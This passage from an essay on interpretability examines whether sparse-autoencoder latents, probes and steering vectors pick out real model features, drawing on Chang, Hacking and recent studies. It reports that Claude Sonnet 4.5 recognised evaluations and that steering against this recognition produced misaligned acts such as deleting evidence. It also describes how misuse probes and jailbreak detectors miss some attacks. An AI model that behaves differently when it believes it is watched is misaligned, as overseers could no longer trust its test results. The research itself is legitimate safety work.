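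Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. At each stage, people used their existing standard to build a better one, then corrected the old standard with the new one. They could tell the new standard was better because measurements agreed more closely and more activities worked, without comparing either standard with the true temperatures.

Interpretability researchers run something close to Regnault's test when they repeat an SAE's training from a different random start. The latents that Paulo and Belrose failed to recover resemble the mercury thermometers, while the more stable region that Gerasimov and colleagues found is more like the air thermometers. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because instruments of the same type can all be wrong in the same way. Chemists, engine builders and many others used the temperature scale, so a mistake in it was likely to cause trouble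 for someone. Latents are usually not used so widely, and if one hospital uses a latent for one filter, there is very little to reveal a mistake in it.

### What has to fit in the hospital's filter

In Chang's terms, the hospital's activity is sorting staff messages by how strongly each one activates the medicine latent. Its aim is to get clinical questions to the version of the chatbot with extra safeguards. It belongs to a larger system of practice, running a safe chatbot, which also includes updating the model and having a nurse check samples. The latent is only one part, and several others have to fit:

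| Part | What it has to fit | What a failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold above which a message counts as clinical | the length and style of staff messages | one-line questions about a dose fall below it |
| The SAE | the version of the model in use | after an update, the latent starts responding to messages about parking |
| The nurse's sample | the errors that matter most | the nurse sees only messages that the filter picked out, so no one notices the ones it missed |
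| The label "medicine" | the engineers' plans for new kinds of message | patients start using the chatbot, and the filter misses questions that the label led the engineers to expect it to catch |

The first three failures could happen even if the label were right. An accuracy of 97% shows that these parts fit reasonably well for staff messages, if the nurse's sample is fair. It is much weaker evidence about the last row, because the engineers have not yet used the label to plan for anything new.

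Chang's necessity test makes this more precise. Suppose the engineers stop believing the latent represents medicine and decide it responds to formal register. They could keep the same threshold, and the filter would sort every message as before. The label is therefore as unnecessary to this activity as the ether is to solving Maxwell's equations. But the engineers do need to believe that the latent is usually active on clinical questions from staff and usually inactive on their other messages. If they denied that, they would have no reason to use the filter.

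The choice of label starts to matter when the hospital plans to admit patients. Engineers who accept the label "medicine" would extend the filter unchanged, while those who accept "formal register" would first add another way of catching chatty messages. The first plan fails if the latent responds to formality, and the second wastes some effort if it responds to medicine. Because the label now guides the engineers' plan, the plan's success or failure is evidence about the label.

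Whether the latent is real in Chang's sense depends on how the engineers identify it. If they mean entry i in a certain dictionary, with its direction dᵢ, then it is real because the filter relies on it. That is a modest result, since someone trained the dictionary to contain it. If they mean the component that the model itself uses to represent medicine, the filter doesn't rely on such a component existing, so the filter's success is no reason to believe in one.

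### Is coherence too easy to achieve?

El Mawas gives a case from cell biology that closely resembles the hospital case. Biologists find the nuclei of cells with a stain called DAPI, which binds to regions of DNA rich in adenine and thymine and glows blue under a fluorescence microscope. Suppose a biologist wrongly believes that DAPI binds to the membrane around the nucleus. She will still find nuclei roughly 95% of the time, because a cell's DNA is inside its nucleus for about 23 hours of a typical 24-hour cycle. Her activity looks coherent by any standard that Chang supplies, and El Mawas argues that Chang's account would then make her belief true.

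El Mawas considers that Chang could reply that the belief isn't necessary for her success, and answers that the correct belief isn't necessary either, since she finds most nuclei without it. Chang might then prefer whichever belief gives the highest success rate. But someone who believes that DAPI binds equally to all four bases will find nuclei just as well as someone who knows that it doesn't.

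El Mawas proposes judging an activity's coherence within its whole system of practice, and requiring systematic success there. Biologists use DAPI for more than finding nuclei, and they fail when they try to stain a stretch of DNA rich in the other two bases, which rules out equal binding to all four. This seems the right repair for features too, and the chatty post tests the medicine latent's label in the same way. The repair also addresses a problem with Chang's 2022 definition. Engineers can run the filter by relying on either "medicine" or "formal register", so both labels would have some truth even though they give conflicting accounts of what the latent responds to. A wider set of activities would distinguish them. But the repair only helps if the system contains such activities, and a hospital that only runs the filter would have none.

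Two speakers raised related worries at *Can realism allow pluralism and contingency?*, a 2022 conference on Chang's book held by the Archives Henri-Poincaré in Nancy. Ilkka Niiniluoto pointed out that many peoples have lived harmonious and successful lives while believing in fairies and witches. He thought coherence might be a valuable criterion of truth but should not itself be called truth, much as Russell had complained about James. Catherine Kendig objected that coherence can't distinguish systems worth keeping from those that leave out information or depend on entrenched mistakes. In the case of species, for example, biologists may take the stability of a cluster of organisms as a sign that it is a natural group, but stability alone can't establish that.

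Chang denies that his standard is easy to meet. In *Realism for Realistic People* he answers the old charge that pragmatists call any convenient idea true by saying that our wishes don't determine whether our ideas work in practice. He is right, and this rules out many labels. It doesn't rule out the hospital's label, because people can succeed with a wrong idea as long as they never do anything that depends on the part that is wrong.

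### Who judges that an activity is coherent?

Dewulf (2026), in *Chang's Hermeneutic Operational Coherence*, finds the notion of operational coherence ambiguous. He reads Chang as making coherence depend on how individuals evaluate their own activities, and he thinks Chang is vague about what limits their freedom to evaluate as they like. Without a limit, the position risks becoming a relativism in which each person decides what is coherent. The hospital could easily face this problem, because an engineer who sees 97 of 100 messages go to the right place may think that everything fits together, while a nurse who has read the other three may not.

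Dewulf discusses three safeguards that Chang offers: people must not be deceiving themselves, the coherence must be full, and their success must be causally connected to mind-independent reality. Dewulf argues that all three conflict with Chang's wish to treat success in science and in daily life alike. He proposes that the community and history of a practice could supply the limits, but thinks this would be in tension with Chang's use of truth, reality and progress to defend the authority of science. Meng, in *A Review of Hasok Chang's Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, likewise thinks that Chang neglects the social side of science.

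For features, the causal safeguard is the most useful of the three, even if it causes problems for Chang elsewhere. Engineers can rewrite some clinical messages in a chatty style and run them through the filter, which is a fairly easy way to test whether it works because of medical content. The social limits are weaker here than in an older science, because researchers have had only a few years to agree on what counts as a good latent. A hospital, by contrast, has long experience of which questions are clinical and which mistakes are dangerous.

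Even scientists in a well-established community can disagree about which practice is more coherent. Léna Soler gave the example of quantum physics, where David Bohm proposed an alternative to the orthodox theory in 1952. The two theories make the same predictions but give contradictory descriptions of the world. Their supporters disagree about which practice is more coherent and successful, partly because they disagree about what physics should aim for. Chang tells scientists to make their practices as coherent as they can, and Soler asked what this advice amounts to when they can't agree on which practice is more coherent.

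Chang's pluralism partly answers this, since he can recommend pursuing both. Interpretability researchers also have an advantage over the physicists, because rival accounts of a latent normally predict different results for some text or ablation. Disputes over aims are harder to settle. One laboratory may count a dictionary as a success if it detects medical questions, and another only if it helps explain how the model answers them. Each can be right about its own activity. If they state their aims before running the tests, they can at least avoid mistaking this for a disagreement about the latents, but a third party can't use operational coherence to decide which aim deserves funding.

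### Richmond on representation in the brain

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about what particular brain areas represent, also without known correct answers to check against. Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* takes a pragmatist approach to the problem but keeps a more conventional realism than Chang does. Richmond asks what neuroscientists gain by thinking of neural activity as representing something, whereas philosophers usually ask what property a pattern of activity must have to count as a representation. He answers that thinking this way lets neuroscientists use the structure of something outside the brain as a model of what happens inside it.

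He illustrates this with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships. Researchers describe one of its parts, a pin moving in a slot, in terms of an irregularity in the moon's motion, because that irregularity models the part's behavior well. They don't need to decide whether the part represents the moon in some philosophically rigorous sense. Similarly, neuroscientists who say that a brain area represents faces are using the relation between an object's visible details and its being a face to model how brain activity leads to recognition. The explanation succeeds only if the model is accurate about causes in the brain.

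One of Richmond's examples closely resembles the choice between "medicine" and "formal register". Place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus, are active when an animal is in a particular location, but their activity also correlates with which way a mouse is about to turn. Researchers found that this correlation arises only because mice tend to move to one side as they prepare to turn, which is a good reason to model the cells by location. Similarly, a latent might correlate with formal register only because most medical texts are formal, or the other way round.

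Richmond calls his approach methodological nominalism. He sets aside the question of what all representations have in common, because he thinks no one needs the answer to understand how these explanations work. He points out that an ecologist can correctly explain a change in fish populations by a loss of trees even if no one can define "fish" or "tree". He is still a realist about neurons and their activity, and he takes neuroscientists' claims about causes in the brain to be true or false.

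This approach suits the mechanism claim fairly well. On Richmond's account, saying that the latent represents medicine would mean that the medical domain provides an accurate and useful model of what the latent does between the network's input and output. Researchers would need ablations and similar experiments to support this claim, because a successful filter isn't a model of causes inside the network. They would not need a general definition of representation like the one Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose.

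For Richmond, calling a response a misrepresentation marks it as a departure from the pattern that scientists want to explain, and they may often leave it out of the model. The risk is that a researcher who favors the label "medicine" could dismiss the latent's response to the gardeners' species names in this way. Richmond's safeguard is to compare how much each account has to leave out and what it gains by doing so. If the latent also responds to legal maxims and church documents, "medicine" needs a growing list of exceptions, while "Latin-derived vocabulary" needs none.

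## Detecting and predicting with features

The hospital's filter is a detector that takes in a message and outputs a decision about it. Detection is the easiest use of a feature to score, because anyone with labelled examples can count the errors and compare them with another method's. Several companies now rely on probes to detect things in their users' messages. Their evidence that the detectors work is fairly good, but it is much weaker evidence of what the detectors have found inside the model.

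### Building and scoring a detector

To build a detector, researchers usually fit a logistic probe to the activations x at one layer, often for the last token only. It converts each activation into an estimated probability p that the text has the labelled property:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

The probability p is 0.5 when the weighted sum w·x + b is zero, and it approaches 1 as the sum grows. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the total loss small. The loss for a text is −log p if it has the property and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. An engineer can then pick a threshold and flag every text whose p exceeds it. Researchers often compare probes by AUC, which doesn't require a threshold. AUC is the chance that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it, so it is 0.5 for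 guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

A sparse probe applies the same formula to a few SAE latents instead of x. The researcher averages each latent's activity separately over the texts with and without the property, keeps the k latents whose two averages differ most, and fits a weight for each. The hospital's filter is a sparse probe with k = 1.

An SAE computes its latents from x and loses some of x, so a sparse probe never has more information than an ordinary one. The argument for sparse probes is that they might learn better. An ordinary probe has thousands of weights, enough to fit accidental patterns in a small training set, while a probe with 16 meaningful inputs should fit fewer of them.

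Researchers can check whether a probe has merely memorised its training set by testing it on new examples from the same source. To check whether it relies on something that accompanies the property only in that source, they need texts from elsewhere. *When Benchmarks Lie* describes a detector of malicious prompts, trained on a collection of 18 datasets, that performed well on held-out prompts but far worse when its developers held out whole datasets.

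### Sparse probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested the argument for sparse probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Their baselines were five standard methods for classifying raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

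They tested whether sparse probes add anything for someone who already has the five baselines. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and then scored it on separate test data. They did this once with sparse probes among the options and once without, and called the comparison the "quiver of arrows". It guards against trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score, which will look good even if none of the SAEs is really better.

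With plenty of balanced data, a sparse probe won the selection on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including sparse probes slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues had not expected much of a gain there, because a large clean dataset leaves little for a better choice of inputs to contribute. They had more hope for four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they changed | Result for sparse probes |
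|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful gain from adding them |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples have the property | no meaningful gain from adding them |
| Label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped | no better than logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | altered test texts, such as translations, on 8 tasks | often worse than logistic regression |

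In the last two conditions, the validation data would have been a misleading basis for choosing a method, so the paper directly compares one sparse probe with logistic regression.

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, and it did not activate on the French phrase. Its automatically generated label, "mentions of living rooms", omitted the restriction to English, although the label accurately described every text the researchers had used to choose the latent.

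Sparse probes seemed to have some advantages, but most of them faded once the baselines improved. A latent that responded to ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset, and inspection showed that the labels were often wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression picked out the same kind of mislabelled sentence. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a latent for punctuation revealed that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same pattern with logistic regression when they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most to punctuation.

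Sparse probes gained another advantage from using every token instead of only the last one. They beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token, and on 19.6% when the sparse probes used each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text. That figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use every token, through a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. Kantamneni and Engels first published their results in a post subtitled "Absolutely something!", and later added a note that the results had become "substantially more negative".

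The single latent partly kept one advantage over logistic regression. On the sentences that the grammar dataset had mislabelled, it agreed more often with a panel of three language models, probably because logistic regression had enough weights to learn some of the labelling mistakes, while the latent had only one weight. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences.

These results are strong evidence against adding sparse probes to a practitioner's usual methods, at least for these models and SAEs. They are weaker evidence about whether the latents are the model's own units because, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

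### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Around the same time, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a narrower test in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They tried to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose, a task they chose partly because people outside interpretability care about it. They expected ordinary probes to do best on familiar prompts and sparse probes to do best on unfamiliar ones.

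The probes were trained on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer a request it should refuse. The unfamiliar set came from different datasets and used two jailbreaks absent from the training prompts. It also included harmless requests containing harmful-looking text, such as one to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. A probe that had only learned to detect alarming words would fail on these requests.

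The ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training set well. Sparse probes with around 20 latents fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations lost only about 0.002 of AUC on familiar prompts but about 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had discarded some of the information that mattered most for unfamiliar prompts.

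The comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the team noticed this because one of the best SAE latents responded to question marks. They cleaned the data before training either kind of probe, so the linear probe benefited too.

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. The relevant concepts may be simple but missing or blurred in these dictionaries. Or the dictionaries may contain latents for misleading patterns as well as for relevant concepts, and sparsity alone would not make a probe select the relevant ones. They suspected a mixture of these. They later gave SAE research lower priority, citing this result and others, including the AxBench benchmark's negative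 finding on steering.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. He thought that sparse probes might not generalise much better even if SAEs split activations perfectly into meaningful latents. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for example by removing those that look irrelevant. He also argued that anyone who uses a linear probe only to classify, and never looks at its direction, isn't doing interpretability.

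A member of the team replied that SAEs justified on practical grounds should be useful for tasks people care about, and that a gap this large suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts. The reply is convincing about the SAEs' practical value, but Marks is right that the experiment can't show whether the SAE missed the model's concepts or the model has no compact concept of harmful intent.

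### Probes in deployed systems

Later in 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire reported the opposite result. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector of personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese company. For privacy reasons, the developers trained on invented messages and then tested on real ones. Sparse probes generalized to the real messages much better than probes on raw activations, and Rakuten deployed them. Goodfire suggests that the result may differ from earlier studies because the data changed more between training and use, the text was Japanese, the dictionary was smaller, or the task was to label individual tokens.

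A small language model that the developers had trained for the task matched the sparse probes on one measure and beat them on another. Goodfire still preferred probes because adding new ones takes few resources. It describes the latents behind the detector as very interpretable but does not report results to support this. The activations came from Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the model that answers users, so the latents are not evidence about how the answering model works.

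Google has deployed probes in its Gemini models to detect misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the work on requests for help with cyberattacks. The hardest change was in length. An ordinary linear probe averages its score over all the tokens, so one malicious request in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens hardly affects the result. The probe they selected instead scores short stretches of ten tokens and keeps the highest. The percentages below are the shares of attacks that each method missed:

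| Method | Short prompts | Very long prompts | Attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by using the probe for the clear cases and sending the remaining 8% or so to Gemini, though the margins of error are wide. They chose among designs by error rate, trained each one from 100 random starting points, and kept the best. The selected design passes the activations through a small neural network and combines the outputs of ten separately weighted parts. It is a good detector, but "the model's cyberattack feature" would be a poor description of it because it doesn't correspond to any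 one direction in the model.

Anthropic uses a linear probe to help guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the logistic formula at every token to activations from all layers, joined into one list. If the smoothed score is high, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Testers who spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the system found one serious vulnerability.

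Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on attempted jailbreaks agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. They infer that the probe "appears to leverage signals that complement" the ones the external classifiers use. This explains why combining the probe with an external classifier helps, and it gives a practical reason to look inside the model, but it doesn't identify the signals. The probe did worse when they restricted it to fewer layers, so the signals it uses seem to be spread through the network.

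### Information that a model carries but may not use

A successful probe shows that people can decode a property from the activations. Researchers who probed earlier language models for grammar often took a probe's success to mean that the model had learned grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang pointed out that the probe itself might have learned the task. They devised control tasks in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be in category 7. The model can't have learned these categories, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised each word's label.

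Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Probes with a hidden layer, which were popular at the time, could learn the random labels well, and simple linear probes were more selective. The hospital could run a similar test by giving every drug and every piece of equipment a random label and training a probe on those labels. If the probe learned them as easily as it learned "clinical", its accuracy on "clinical" would be little evidence of what the model had computed.

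Selectivity doesn't establish that the model uses the property. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (c + n, n), where c is 1 for medical texts and 0 for others, and n is something unrelated, such as the length of the text. A probe with weights w = (1, −1) recovers c exactly, because (c + n) − n = c. But if everything later in the network depends only on the second number, the model never uses c, and removing c from the first number wouldn't change any output.

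The same example shows why a probe's weights can be a bad guide to where a model represents a property. Here c appears only in the first number, so its direction is (1, 0). The probe's second weight only cancels out n. Adding a multiple of w to the activation would also change the second number, and with it everything the model does with length. If n has the same average in both groups, subtracting the average activation of non-medical texts from that of medical texts would give the right direction, (1, 0).

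*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a similar split in real models. Probes could flag likely hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) before the model had written anything, but steering with the probes did not correct the answers in any of the seven models tested. This counts against the idea that what the probes detect causes the wrong answers, though steering could also have failed because the probes' weights were good for detection but bad for intervention. The probes had limited value even as detectors. In models above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output predicted hallucinations about as well or better, although this measure is not available until the model has begun to answer.

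How much information a model seems to leave unused also depends on how it is prompted. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), a probe scored vulnerable code above its corrected version in 61% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, on kinds of weakness absent from the probe's training data. The probe did clearly better than asking the model directly or showing it a few examples first, but its lead over prompting the model to reason step by step was narrow and not always statistically significant. With the right prompt, the model may therefore have been able to find much of the same information through its own reasoning.

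### What a working detector entitles people to say

Suppose the hospital's engineers replace their latent with a logistic probe, train it on messages that nurses have labelled, and find that it sorts 97% of new staff messages correctly. They can say that, for messages like those in the test, the probe separates clinical questions from other messages as these nurses would, at the measured error rates. If the probe also beats a keyword list and a text classifier trained on the same labels, they can say that using the activations is worthwhile. If it is simple and does poorly on a control task, they can add that the activations at that layer carry information about whatever separates the two groups of messages.

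Researchers can't yet say that the information is about medicine, because formal wording might separate the groups just as well. Lamsiyah and colleagues count the evidence for a predictive claim as strong only if researchers also test generalisation, check that predictions scored 0.9 are right about 90% of the time, give rival methods the same labelled data, and look for confounding properties and for test examples that leaked into training. Passing all these checks would still leave open whether the model uses the information, which Lamsiyah and colleagues treat as a separate claim that needs evidence from interventions.

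A latent can also fail as a detector and still describe the model accurately. A commenter in the discussion that Marks joined imagined a model with its own concept of "schmarmful" intent, which almost always agrees with what people call harmful. A latent that captured this concept exactly would score lower than a probe trained on human labels, because the score measures agreement with people. Someone who relied on benchmark scores would discard the latent, even though it would describe the model better than the probe and so better support the mechanism claim.

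The commenter suggested using only part of a request to predict the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. The model's behaviour would then determine the right answers, so a latent for "schmarmful" intent could beat a probe for harmful intent. That would be better evidence about the model than another score against human labels, but it would still be a correlation, since the latent might accompany whatever causes the refusal without contributing to it. Finding out whether the refusal depends on the latent requires changing the latent's activity and seeing what the model does.

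## Steering a model with features

Steering is the most direct way to make that change. A direction can control a model even if the model never uses it, so an output that changes as the label predicts does not prove that the feature is real, though a well-known argument in philosophy suggests it does. SAE latents have also done badly at steering compared with simple baselines.

### Adding a direction to the activations

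Papers on steering usually write the earlier formula, x + αd, as

h → h + αv

where h is the activation at some layer, v is the steering vector and α is still the strength. Researchers often apply the change at every token, and a negative α steers the model away from the concept.

A common way to get v is the difference of means:

v = (mean of h over medical texts) − (mean of h over other texts)

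An SAE provides v without labelled texts, because its decoder contains a direction dᵢ for every latent. Some researchers instead clamp the latent, fixing its activity at a chosen value α. If they also add back the part of h that the SAE did not reconstruct, the result is h + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ, where fᵢ is the latent's original activity. Clamping therefore also adds a multiple of dᵢ, but the multiple is larger on tokens where the latent was less active.

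Researchers have to find α by trial and error. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the example of a latent for hair in one of Google's Gemma 2 models. When the model continued a sentence beginning "She saw", a small α changed nothing. A larger α made the model write about a girl in a crowd with messy hair, and a still larger one made it repeat the word "hair".

The damage from steering also depends on the vector. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compares vectors made from different selections of data. At the highest strength, one vector produced the intended behaviour in 79% of outputs with no degenerate text, while another produced it in 52% of outputs and degenerate text in 48%. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the steering strength and the amount of damage.

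### Hacking's argument from manipulation

Chang took his test for phlogiston partly from Ian Hacking, who set out his argument in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). A friend of Hacking's was looking for free quarks, particles whose charge would be a third of an electron's. The experiment required changing the charge on a tiny niobium ball, which the friend said they did by spraying it with positrons or electrons. Hacking concluded, as quoted in the London Review of Books' review, that "if you can spray them then they are real". The reviewer compares this to Samuel Johnson kicking a stone to refute Berkeley, who held that matter doesn't exist.

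Hacking, though, thought the electron stopped being hypothetical only once physicists could use it systematically to affect other parts of nature. As they came to understand its causal powers, they built devices that used it to produce well-understood effects. His friend's experiment, for example, aimed to find out about quarks and took electrons for granted. *Reference, Success and Entity Realism* (2012) describes Hacking as rescuing realism by placing it in a pragmatist setting, since his argument relies on what scientists do in the laboratory.

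Applied to steering, Hacking's argument would need to show that the model has a variable of its own, such as one for medicine, and that adding v changes it. The existence of v itself is not in doubt, because the researcher computed v and added it to the model, whereas an electron gun emits particles that existed before anyone built the gun. To meet Hacking's standard, researchers would have to know in advance what adding v will do, get that effect reliably across prompts, and use it to learn about something else.

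### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering has the effects that labels predict. For each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, they took 500 concepts from the automatically generated labels of SAE latents. The methods that need training data received 144 examples per concept. The positive examples were responses that a language model wrote to include the concept, and the negative ones were the unsteered model's ordinary responses. The researchers then tested whether each method could make the model include the concept in its answers to ten unrelated instructions.

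A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, while a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. An answer that repeats "hair" therefore earns nothing for mentioning the concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half. They also tested how well most of the methods detect the concepts in text. The scores below are averages over the four layers:

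| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

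Asking the model to include the concept worked more than five times as well as steering with the SAE latents, so prompting is the better choice for someone who wants text about medicine. The result is less informative about the latents themselves because developers train these models to follow prompts, as Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?*. The difference of means is a better comparison for judging the latents, since it also adds a single direction at the same layer. It did better than the labelled latent on about 59% of concepts, with ties counted as half.

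The detection scores hardly predict the steering scores. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of means but was less than half as good at steering. This may be because a probe's weights can serve only to cancel out something irrelevant, as in the earlier example with two-number activations. Using the labelled examples to choose latents made the latents much better at detection but slightly worse at steering.

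In every method that adds a direction, increasing the strength made the model follow instructions less well. In the later layers, it also generally brought more of the concept into the answers. In the earlier layers, the concept score rose and then fell, so too much strength reduced both the concept score and instruction following.

A latent may score low because adding its direction has no consistent effect, or because it has a consistent effect that the label doesn't describe. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that labels are part of the problem, because automatic labelling tends to pick out particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

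### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

Arad and colleagues thought that Wu and colleagues had steered with the wrong latents. Labels usually come from the texts that activate a latent, but the effect of adding its direction may be quite different. To measure the two separately, they first listed the 20 tokens that each latent's direction most favours when the model's final step converts it into scores for tokens. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures whether boosting the latent makes the model more likely to write a token from the list. They gave the model the words "In my experience," and computed

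P = (1 − r/V) · p

where p is the probability of the listed token that the model ranks highest, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the latent boosted minus P without.

The hair latent had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Another latent, which responded to the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost 0. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from "primary". High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones, and few latents had both.

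On two layers of the larger Gemma model, Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. This filter raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 on one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 on the other. Comparing the filtered scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported would overstate the filter's effect, because Arad and colleagues' unfiltered scores were already higher. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain this difference. The filter also seems to have removed the concepts whose latents failed, while the other methods' averages cover all concepts. Even with the filter, the latents scored well below prompting, which scored about 1.07 on both layers.

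Their main point still holds. A criterion based on usefulness will keep mostly different latents depending on whether the use is detection or steering. If the medicine latent steers badly, that is no reason to doubt that it detects medical text or that the model uses it. Later layers might use it to work out which illness a message describes, in which case adding more of it would not make the model talk more about illness.

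Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They matched latents with the tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and tuned the strength separately for each latent. On several forums the latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting. Prompting also did better with the simpler labels, so the concepts were probably easier than the original ones. When they measured only whether the concept appeared in the answer, latents did nearly as well as prompting. Also selecting latents by output score made little difference, which surprised them because the rest of their procedure relies only on correlations.

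This is good evidence that well-chosen labels often predict what a latent does to the output. Jørgensen and Hansen still don't recommend steering for products, because they regard it as "*controlled* damage" to the model. They think it is useful in research instead, where it can confirm that a label isn't just an artifact of the texts used to choose it.

Steering with more latents doesn't reliably work better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares methods that rank latents by importance and steer with the top k. None improved consistently as k grew, because beyond some point the extra latents had little effect or were counterproductive.

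### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests

Hacking also wanted people to use an entity to investigate something else. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports an experiment of this kind. Before releasing the model in 2025, researchers noticed that it often said a scenario looked like a test. This made its good behaviour in tests hard to interpret, because it might behave worse if it believed the situation was real.

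The researchers picked 14 vectors that might relate to recognising tests. Ten were the directions of SAE latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real. They steered the model away from each vector in 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. Without steering, the model took no misaligned actions and remarked on the test in over 80 of the scenarios. Steering against any of the 14 vectors made such remarks less common. Steering against some of them also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, and in 5% or fewer for most vectors.

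Steering strongly enough in any direction might have made the model misbehave, so the researchers also steered with ten random SAE latents at the strength they had used for the chosen ones. The remarks became less common, but by less than with the chosen latents, and the model took no misaligned actions. This is convincing evidence that the choice of latent mattered. It is weaker evidence for the four prompt-based vectors, because Anthropic scaled those differently and their lengths varied. Random latents also have meanings of their own, so they are a different control from null features, which are built to have none.

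Anthropic tuned the steering strength ad hoc to get the largest effects it could without badly degrading the output, and left out responses that a classifier marked as garbled. The remaining responses could still have less obvious damage. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without first reasoning about whether it should. The unsteered model usually does reason about this first, even when it misbehaves. Anthropic thinks steering may have partly degraded the model's reasoning.

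The researchers also looked for evidence that didn't require steering. They collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of four of the latents predicted which responses would be misaligned, but only slightly better than chance. The latents therefore explain very little of the model's normal behaviour, if they influence it at all.

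The experiment partly meets Hacking's conditions. The researchers used the vectors to learn about the model's behaviour in tests, much as the physicists used electrons to look for quarks. They could also predict one effect fairly well, since every vector reduced the remarks about tests. But the effect on misaligned actions was much less regular, and Anthropic says it doesn't yet understand the mechanism behind it. It's reasonable to conclude that something these vectors alter contributes to the model's good behaviour in some tests, but more evidence is needed to show that it is the model's recognition of tests.

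### Why a working handle need not be the model's own variable

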